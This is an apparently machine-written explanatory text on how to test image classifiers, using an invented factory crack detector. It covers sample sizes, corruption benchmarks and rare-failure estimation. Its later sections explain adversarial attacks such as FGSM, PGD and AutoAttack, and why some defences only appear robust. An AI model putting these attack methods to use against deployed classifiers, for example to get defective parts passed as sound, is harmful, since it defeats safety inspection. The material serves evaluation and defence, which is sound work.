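The factory's 10,000 images are too few to show that the model misses fewer than one crack in 10,000. Only about 5,000 of them contain cracks, and even a perfect score on those would show only that it misses fewer than about 6 in 10,000.

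This kind of test is impractical for showing very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free runs. A mathematical proof can reduce that number. If it rules out failures for 99% of the inputs that occur in use, testers need to sample only the remaining 1%, and about 30 million runs are enough.

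A test can also allow a few failures if it includes more trials. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a test needs 45 trials if it allows no failures, 77 if it allows one, 105 for two and 132 for three, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns programs that learn by trial and error.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned a model to pass the test. If the test counts only missed cracks, a developer can pass it by making the model label almost everything as cracked. A claim about missed cracks therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

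### What breaks the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that each trial is a separate random draw. Suppose the 10,000 images in the invented example were ten photographs each of 1,000 parts. If the model tends to get all ten photographs of a part right or all ten wrong, the testers have little more information than they would from 1,000 images. In the extreme case, 9,100 correct answers would again give a lower bound of only 89.4%, and the model would fail. Repeating the noise test ten times on each image causes the same problem.

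In its audits, TÜV AUSTRIA has found a worse form of dependence, in which images from the same video sequence appear in both the training and test data. The model has then been trained on images almost identical to those in the test. Adding more such images to the test set does not help, because each one also biases the result in the model's favour.

Reusing a test set gradually leaks information about it. A team might test 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy just below 90%, and submit whichever one passes. If each version gets a fresh sample and has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%. On a shared test set, the chance is lower because the versions tend to fail on the same images, but it is still above 5%. The team can choose a version using one set and keep an untouched set for the final test.

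Schweighofer and colleagues warn that testing several requirements on the same data also makes at least one wrong conclusion more likely. This is a serious problem if a provider can choose which successes to report. If the model must meet every criterion, as in the factory, a model that misses one of the accuracy criteria still has at most about a 5% chance of passing the test for that criterion. The extra tests mainly increase the risk of rejecting a good model.

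Testers can also go wrong by deciding when to stop based on the results. Suppose a team using the figures from *CORE-RL* plans 45 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 77. A program that fails 5% of the time then has two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 10% to about 14.5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to limit false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, requires testers to fix the sample size before seeing any outcomes. Other statistical methods exist for tests that may stop early, but they generally need more trials.

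It is harder for a reader to detect that a provider chose the criterion after seeing the results. Suppose the example model scores 95% under weak noise, 91% under moderate noise and 82% under strong noise. A provider who has seen these scores can claim that the model scores at least 90% under moderate noise, and the report will look the same as one from a provider who chose that noise level because the factory's cameras produce it.

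Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that medicine had a similar problem. Early drug approvals relied on the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, researchers had to show that a trial was large enough and register their plans in advance. A model's provider can likewise date and file the claim, the sample size, the number of failures allowed and the stopping rule before running the model on the first test image.

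## Measuring robustness to noise and natural corruption

Once a claim is on file, the testers have to produce the disturbed images it describes. The factory's noise criterion concerns a corruption, which is an unintended perturbation. Blur, fog, poor light and image compression are other corruptions. Software can add most of them to thousands of test images in minutes. The value of the tests depends on whether the testers picked disturbances that will affect the camera in use, at realistic strengths.

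### Choosing disturbances and severities

Testers begin by listing everything that can degrade the picture between the object and the model. In the invented factory, the sensor produces noise in weak light, the moving belt blurs the parts, lamps fade with age, oil settles on the lens and the camera compresses its files. A ready-made list is likely to have gaps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the best-known one, ImageNet-C, includes no occlusions, shifts or rotations. It would therefore miss parts lying crooked on the belt, which are common.

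The corruption strengths should come from measurements on site. For sensor noise, the testers can photograph a stationary part twice in the same light and subtract one picture from the other. Both pictures contain noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of a single picture. A standard deviation of 0.113 in the difference would therefore correspond to the 0.08 in the factory's criterion. The testers can calculate motion blur from the belt speed and the exposure time. At half a metre a second, a part moves 0.5 mm during a one-millisecond exposure, which makes the blur five pixels long if each pixel covers 0.1 mm. A few weeks of such measurements give a typical value, a bad one and the worst on record, which can serve as three severities.

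Some of the standard severity levels are poorly suited to testing. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, cite earlier work that found the lowest of the usual five levels too weak and the highest too strong, and they test only at the middle one. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest level because it often hides the object. If a model inspects factory parts for cracks, and nobody could find the crack in a disturbed image, an error on that image reveals little about the model, although the factory still has to decide what to do with such images. Testers can ask inspectors to label a sample of the disturbed images to check whether the cracks are still visible.

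The testers then apply one disturbance at one severity to the whole test set, keep the original labels and count the right answers. They should add each disturbance at the point where it would arise in the real system, so sensor noise, for example, comes before file compression. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports a model that was 57% accurate when severe noise was added to images in memory, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, whose images are lightly compressed JPEGs. A person can hardly see the difference between the two sets.

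The result is a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each severity, and every figure needs its own confidence bound. For the factory, each cell should also report sound and cracked parts separately, because blur can hide a thin crack without making a sound part look cracked.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard form of this test. It applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the image set, together called ImageNet-C.

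Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

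The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. A second measure subtracts each model's error on clean images, to show how much the corruption itself costs:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the factory compares its model with an older one on two corruptions, each at one severity. The numbers are invented.

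| | Clean | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the factory's model | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| Error of the baseline | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| Corruption error | | 9/18 = 0.50 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Relative corruption error | | 5/12 = 0.42 | 15/14 = 1.07 |

The mean corruption error is 0.725, so the new model appears to be more than a quarter better than the old one. On blur, however, it loses 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the old model loses 14. The mean of the relative errors, 0.74, does not show this either. With 10,000 test images, the new model would pass the factory's noise criterion, which does not cover blur. About half the test images show cracks, so if all the errors on blurred images were missed cracks, the model would miss 38% of the cracks. A buyer who receives only a mean corruption error should ask for the table of errors used to calculate it.

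Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar disagreement in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error from 100% to 76.7%. ResNet-50's relative score was 105%, which means it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Its mean corruption error was lower because it was more accurate to begin with. Some larger networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a mean corruption error of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%. Clean accuracy is not a reliable guide to robustness in newer models either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

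Scores with different baselines are not comparable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the least accurate model it tests as the baseline for each of two question sets. On the easier set, Qwen3-VL-30B scores between 56% and 71% in every category of corruption. On the harder set, all the models score between 85% and 102%. The baseline for the harder set gets 69% of the questions wrong even without corruption, so corruption can't add much to its errors, and the ratios cluster near 100%.

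The mean also gives every corruption and severity the same weight, however often each occurs. If 90% of the factory's pictures were clean, 8% noisy and 2% blurred, the expected error would be 0.90 × 4% + 0.08 × 9% + 0.02 × 19% = 4.7%. This weighted figure predicts the total number of mistakes better, but it can hide periods when the error is much higher. For example, the blurred pictures may all come from one shift when the belt ran fast, and nearly one in five answers during that shift would be wrong.

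### Counting changes of answer

A camera often takes several pictures of the same object, and a model that alternates between "sound" and "cracked" is hard to use even if most of its answers are right. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test, ImageNet-P, to measure this instability. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ steps from one frame to the next. For $m$ such sequences, the flip probability of model $f$ is the share of steps at which its answer changes:

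$$\text{FP}^f = \frac{\text{number of changes of answer in all sequences}}{m(n-1)}$$

Frames with random noise have no natural order, so the test compares each one with the clean image. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over ten kinds of perturbation.

When the images changed gradually in scale, the ResNet-18 network changed its predicted label between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. This amounts to nearly five label changes over 30 steps, even though the object looks the same throughout.

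The formula doesn't include the right answers, so testers can run this test on unlabelled footage from the site, which is much cheaper to collect. But a model that classifies every part as sound has a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate is useful only alongside accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports both kinds of measure for 13 models on 849 questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. Its question set favours pictures on which corruption makes a difference. This helps diagnose faults, but it means the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

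### When the model has seen the test before

Developers often train models on altered copies of pictures, a technique called augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. Leaving out the exact corruptions is not enough, because other augmentations can resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several networks with different augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had been trained on. Networks trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a picture, which look like blur, did much better than one trained on clean pictures. Training with colour changes did not help.

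To find out how much this inflates scores, Mintun and colleagues created ten new corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on the new set. The table shows three of these methods, with their gains over ordinary training in percentage points.

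| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment (combinations of common image edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (square patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix (a broad mixture of distortions) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

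Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage, while the broad mixture kept more than half. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so greater difficulty of the new corruptions alone does not explain the drops. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding some corruptions back until the final evaluation, as is done with test images.

The factory can still reasonably train its model on noise and blur. If its cameras produce those disturbances, the training is useful, and a good score on fresh images with the same disturbances is valid evidence that the model handles them, though it can't support a claim about unlisted disturbances.

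Training on web images makes it harder to test a model on corruptions it has not seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain noisy, blurred and compressed images much like those in ImageNet-C. They built six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other images or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models. One large model scored 99.8% on clean images and 24.6% on images with stickers. After training on the distortions it reached 67.4%, so the images still contained enough information to classify many more of them correctly.

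Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into vertical lines. This is good evidence that current models can handle distortions they did not see in training. It is less useful to a factory, where oil on the lens is a greater concern than mosaic distortions.

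*DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's vision foundation model of the same name had the best ImageNet-C result among the models compared. A vision foundation model turns a picture into a list of numbers that other developers can use as input to their own classifiers. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday change, including compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust. The changes shifted the numbers too much and made classifiers that used them less accurate. A company that builds a crack detector on another company's foundation model should therefore test the finished detector, regardless of the foundation model's score on a public benchmark.

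### Whether artificial corruptions predict real ones

Two large studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. To separate robustness from accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

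where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one, and $\beta$ is the changed-test accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary models that score 90% on the standard test score 80% on the changed one, a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points. By this measure, robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

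*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every training method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. The paper concludes that results on artificial corruptions track results on real ones.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. The natural changes in Taori and colleagues' study were mostly new scenes, unusual settings and video frames, and there is no obvious reason why training on noisy images should help a model recognise a chair lying on its side. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results carry over when the artificial and real disturbances look alike. If so, artificial blur can substitute for real blur in a test, although no set of filters can represent everything a camera might record.

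Performance under an artificial corruption can be a poor predictor of performance under the real condition of the same name. Agnihotri and colleagues tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on artificially corrupted images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Across models, average performance on the artificial corruptions correlated with performance on the real photographs at 0.759, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

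An acceptance test still needs pictures collected in the wild, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that collecting them is unnecessary. Models that do better on artificial images tend to do better on real ones, which helps in choosing between models, but a model's two scores can still differ. Even with a perfect correlation, a model could score 91% with artificial noise and 80% with real noise, and so meet the factory's 90% criterion only on the artificial images.

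Better accuracy on artificial corruptions does not always carry over to real photographs. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them while varying the room light and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on the real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training with real photographs from the same set-up, without those augmentations, raised accuracy on the real photographs to 55.8%.

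The camera settings mattered even more than the training. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures, 32.2% on photographs taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting. A factory that controls its lighting and cameras may gain more from adjusting them than from buying a more robust model. One limitation is that the test used photographs of pictures on a screen rather than of real objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor that uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

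The factory can therefore use artificial corruptions for most of its testing and check them against a smaller set of real ones. It might photograph several hundred parts under normal conditions, then again with an old lamp and an oily lens. If accuracy falls further on the second set than on artificially corrupted copies of the first, the artificial test is too easy and the testers need to change it.

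### Estimating rare failures

A model may fail so rarely under noise that ordinary testing finds no errors, and zero-failure tests are impractical for very low failure rates. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates such rates with far fewer runs by using multi-level splitting, a method physicists developed in the 1950s.

It works because a classifier produces a score for each label, and the scores show how close it is to an error. Let $s(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The model fails when $s(x)$ reaches zero. The procedure for one image is:

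1. Draw 10,000 noisy versions of the image and calculate $s$ for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 versions closest to failure. The lowest value of $s$ among them is the first level, and about 10% of all noisy versions reach it.
3. Copy these survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, chosen to follow the noise distribution, and refuse any step that takes it back below the level.
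4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

If each of the first five rounds keeps 10% of the versions and 30% fail in the sixth, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Webb and colleagues tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had already proved that 172 of the network's 500 specified properties could fail. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no failure for eight of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172, typically in about three seconds instead of three minutes. It also worked on an image network with about two million parameters.

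Splitting is mainly useful for very rare failures. With 1,000 small steps for each of the 10,000 copies, every new level takes about ten million runs of the network. Plain sampling can measure a failure rate of one in a thousand quite well with 100,000 runs. For a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs roughly 110 million runs, while plain sampling needs about 100 trillion.

The procedure returns an estimate without a confidence bound. Its random steps may miss a separate group of failures, and the result applies only to the chosen image and noise distribution. If the running estimate falls below a preset threshold, the procedure stops and returns zero, which does not prove that failures are impossible. *SCARCE* (2026) learns from data what comes close to failure, so testers need not supply a function such as $s$. On handwritten digits with random perturbations, where heavy sampling had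 established the true rates, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a carefully tuned older method of the same family.

### Random noise and aimed changes

Webb and colleagues warn that their method may miss failures that an attacker could find. The reason lies in the geometry of images. Suppose a model separates sound parts from cracked ones by a flat boundary and classifies every input on one side as sound. Suppose also that an image lies at an L2 distance of $2\sigma$ from the boundary, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

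An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has $n$ = 150,528 values. Noise changes all of them, and the total length of the change is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or $388\sigma$. But nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. The part that points towards it has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$, however many pixels there are, so the chance of crossing is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%$$

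where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The model is right on 97.7% of the noisy versions. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can move straight towards it and needs a change just over $2\sigma$ long, about 194 times shorter than the noise.

In the hypothetical factory test, $\sigma$ is 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 steps between black and white. If all pixel values matter equally to the model, an attacker could reach the boundary by changing about a tenth of them by one step each.

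A perfect score under noise doesn't show that a model can withstand worst-case changes either. If an image is $6\sigma$ from the decision boundary, the model fails on about one noisy version in a billion, so no ordinary test would find an error. The factory also wants its model to withstand changes of up to four steps in every pixel value. Such a change can be 6.1 units long, which is $76\sigma$. A noise test on 10,000 images can't distinguish between boundaries $6\sigma$ and $76\sigma$ away, but only a model with the more distant boundary would withstand the worst of these changes. Real boundaries are curved, but Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar gap between random and worst-case changes remains as long as the curvature is limited.

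Ford and colleagues use the same geometry to argue that the two kinds of robustness are closely linked. For a flat boundary, the failure rate $\mu$ under noise determines the distance $d$ to the nearest error:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a failure rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. When Ford and colleagues attacked several real networks, they found errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noisy versions of an image fail at a rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of them lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A model therefore cannot be safe against small changes to noisy images unless it makes almost no errors in noise.

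Because resistance to attacks is linked to accuracy in noise, a noise test can help catch bad defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them had improved accuracy in noise. A developer who claims that a model resists attacks should therefore be able to show some improvement in noise. The test is not infallible, because one digit classifier in the study had become more resistant to small attacks without doing better in noise.

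The link also doesn't extend to every corruption. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on attacked images. It was more accurate than an ordinary network on noise and blur but less accurate on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. If the factory hardens its model against attackers, it will have to repeat its tests with faded lamps.

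## Measuring robustness to deliberate attack

Random noise almost never produces the small change that makes a model fail, so testers measuring robustness to attack have to search for that change. The invented factory's criterion is at least 60% accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 steps.

### The attacker's problem

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the search as a constrained optimisation. For an image $x$ with right answer $y$, the attacker wants

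$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta),\, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the loss $L$ is a number that rises as the model $f$ assigns a lower probability to the right answer. The set $S$ contains every change the test allows. The altered pixels must also stay between black and white.

The norm determines how the test measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm in this formula measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so an attacker can alter the whole picture as long as no value changes much. The L2 norm measures the total length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a single value. Bounds in the two norms are hard to compare. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Under the usual L∞ bound of 8/255 (0.0314), the total length can reach 0.0314 × √3,072,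 or 1.74. The usual L2 bound of 0.5 is less than a third of that, but it allows an attacker to change a single value by half its full range.

Testers usually set the bound $\varepsilon$ low enough that a person would still give the altered input the same label. On ImageNet, whose larger images give an attacker many more pixels to change, the usual L∞ bound is 4/255.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send pictures and read the answers, sometimes with a score for each label. The factory assumes a white-box attacker, which is the cautious choice because models get leaked and an attacker can often train a substitute, as Biggio and colleagues did with the PDF detector.

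An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. When there are 1,000 labels, targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters. For example, a supplier who wants to sell defective parts needs the model to classify cracked parts as sound, and gains nothing if it classifies sound parts as cracked.

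### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, takes a single step. The tester calculates the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Then the tester moves each value by the full bound in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

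An L∞ bound limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attack needs only the sign of the loss's slope for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full limit, $\varepsilon$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the worst possible change, and it would raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. In a real network the slopes change as the pixels change, so a pixel that should go up at the start may need to go down later.

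Projected gradient descent (PGD), from 2017, handles this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random change within the bound.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

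In one formula, the change after step $t$ is

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}_S\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y))\right)$$

The projection replaces a change that exceeds the bound with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the bound is 4 brightness levels, $\alpha$ is 1 and a pixel's brightness has already risen by 3.4. Another step up would bring the increase to 4.4, so the projection reduces it to 4. Under an L2 bound, the projection scales down the changes to all pixels by the same factor until their combined L2 length is within the bound.

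PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss an error that it might have found from a different starting point. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, and accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the model's real robustness.

### AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester must also choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, published in 2020, removes most of these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) still uses it as the community standard.

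The first of the four is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

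The second attack runs Auto-PGD on a different loss to get round this. Let $z_y$ be the model's raw score for the right label, $z_t$ the score for a chosen wrong one, and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th highest score. The attack maximises

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

for several wrong labels in turn. Because of the division, a model can't weaken the attack by making all its scores larger. The formula needs at least four labels, however, and the factory's model has two. Its testers would have to replace it with the plain difference between the wrong score and the right one.

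The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current image, calculates the nearest point on it, moves there and repeats, while pulling the result back towards the original. The fourth, Square, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores move towards an error. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made them useless.

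*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a perturbation limit of 4/255. A ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The other three networks scored 1.6 to 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

The four attacks can give very different results on the same model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face-recognition network that had a defence meant to protect its training data and was 95.0% accurate without attack. At a bound of about 8/255, its accuracy was 88.8% under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each version of Auto-PGD. A tester with only black-box tools would have reported a rather robust model, but the network classified no image correctly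 under all four attacks, so its robust accuracy was zero.

### Scoring an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the bound. When there are several attacks, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

In the factory example, which uses invented numbers, the testers attack 1,000 images. Without an attack, the model classifies 960 of them correctly. Attack A fools the model on 300 of those 960, and attack B on 280. Both attacks succeed on 160 images, so at least one succeeds on 420.

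| | Images fooled | Still correct | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 300 | 660 | 66% | 31.3% |
| Attack B | 280 | 680 | 68% | 29.2% |
| A and B together | 420 | 540 | 54% | 43.8% |

The model would pass the 60% criterion against either attack alone, even with the required 95% confidence, since the lower bounds are 63.5% and 65.5%. Against both attacks together it scores 54%, with an upper confidence bound of 56.6%, so it clearly fails, and a larger sample is very unlikely to change that. Averaging the two separate scores to get 67% would be meaningless, because a real attacker can try both attacks and use whichever works.

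To save time, testers can run attack B only on the 660 images that survived attack A. AutoAttack works this way too.

The attack success rate in the table is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Some evaluators also count the 40 images that the model got wrong before the attack, which would raise the joint rate from 43.8% to 46%, so a report has to state the denominator. The factory also needs separate figures for each kind of part. For example, 500 of the images might show cracks, of which the model recognised 480 before the attack. If 330 of the 420 successful attacks were on those 480 images, the model would still recognise only 150 of the 500, or 30%.

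Another measure is the smallest successful perturbation, the size of the smallest change found that makes the model wrong on a given image. Testers who know this size for every image can calculate robust accuracy at any bound as the share of images that need a larger change. A plot of robust accuracy against the bound starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the bound grows.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, measured points on this curve for a small network on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which attacks each picture and then teaches the model to label the attacked version correctly. The last column adds their method, MeanSparse, which replaces small variations in the network's internal values with the average.

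| L∞ bound | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% | 51.4% |
| 16/255 | | 12.0% | 15.4% |

Testing at a single bound can mislead a buyer. MeanSparse raises the model's accuracy by more than two points at 8/255 but lowers it slightly at 2/255, and the two curves cross just above 4/255. A test at 8/255 also can't distinguish the ordinary network from one that fails under the smallest change, since both would score zero. The full curve shows more clearly what adversarial training achieves. The change needed to bring accuracy down to about half grows from just under 1/255 to just under 8/255.

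### RobustBench and the current records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models under fixed bounds so their scores are comparable. It restricts the kinds of model it admits, because a standard attack can make some defences look stronger than they are. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

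*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard in July 2026. The newest model dated from 2024, and MeanSparse versions of earlier models held every first place. The last column gives the scores that Amini and colleagues list for the same models without MeanSparse.

| Images | Bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
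| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 59.56% |

The last column is safer to rely on. The gradient is zero where MeanSparse flattens a value, which can cause AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks to fail without making the model more robust. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and tried an adaptive attack, which removed only a small part of the gain, but they ran it on a small network, not on the record-holding models.

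The leaderboard also omits some of the best results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet at 4/255, nearly nine points above the leader, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. For CIFAR-10, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% at 8/255 for a model whose predictions are partly random. Such models need a different version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over repeated runs, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 75.28%.

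All these numbers are low, which is the more useful fact for a buyer. Even the 71.0% model gets more than a quarter of the pictures wrong when an attacker makes changes that most people would overlook. Only the very best models on ImageNet would meet the factory's 60% criterion, though it may seem lax.

### What more computing power can buy

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten-step attack, each step takes nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Their best model, which scored 73.71%, needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It trained on 500 million samples, seven in eight of them synthetic, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

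To find out what further spending would achieve, they trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the scale of training. For perfect synthetic data it has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training samples and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. $E$ stays, however much anyone spends. Lower-quality synthetic images raise both $E$ and the data term.

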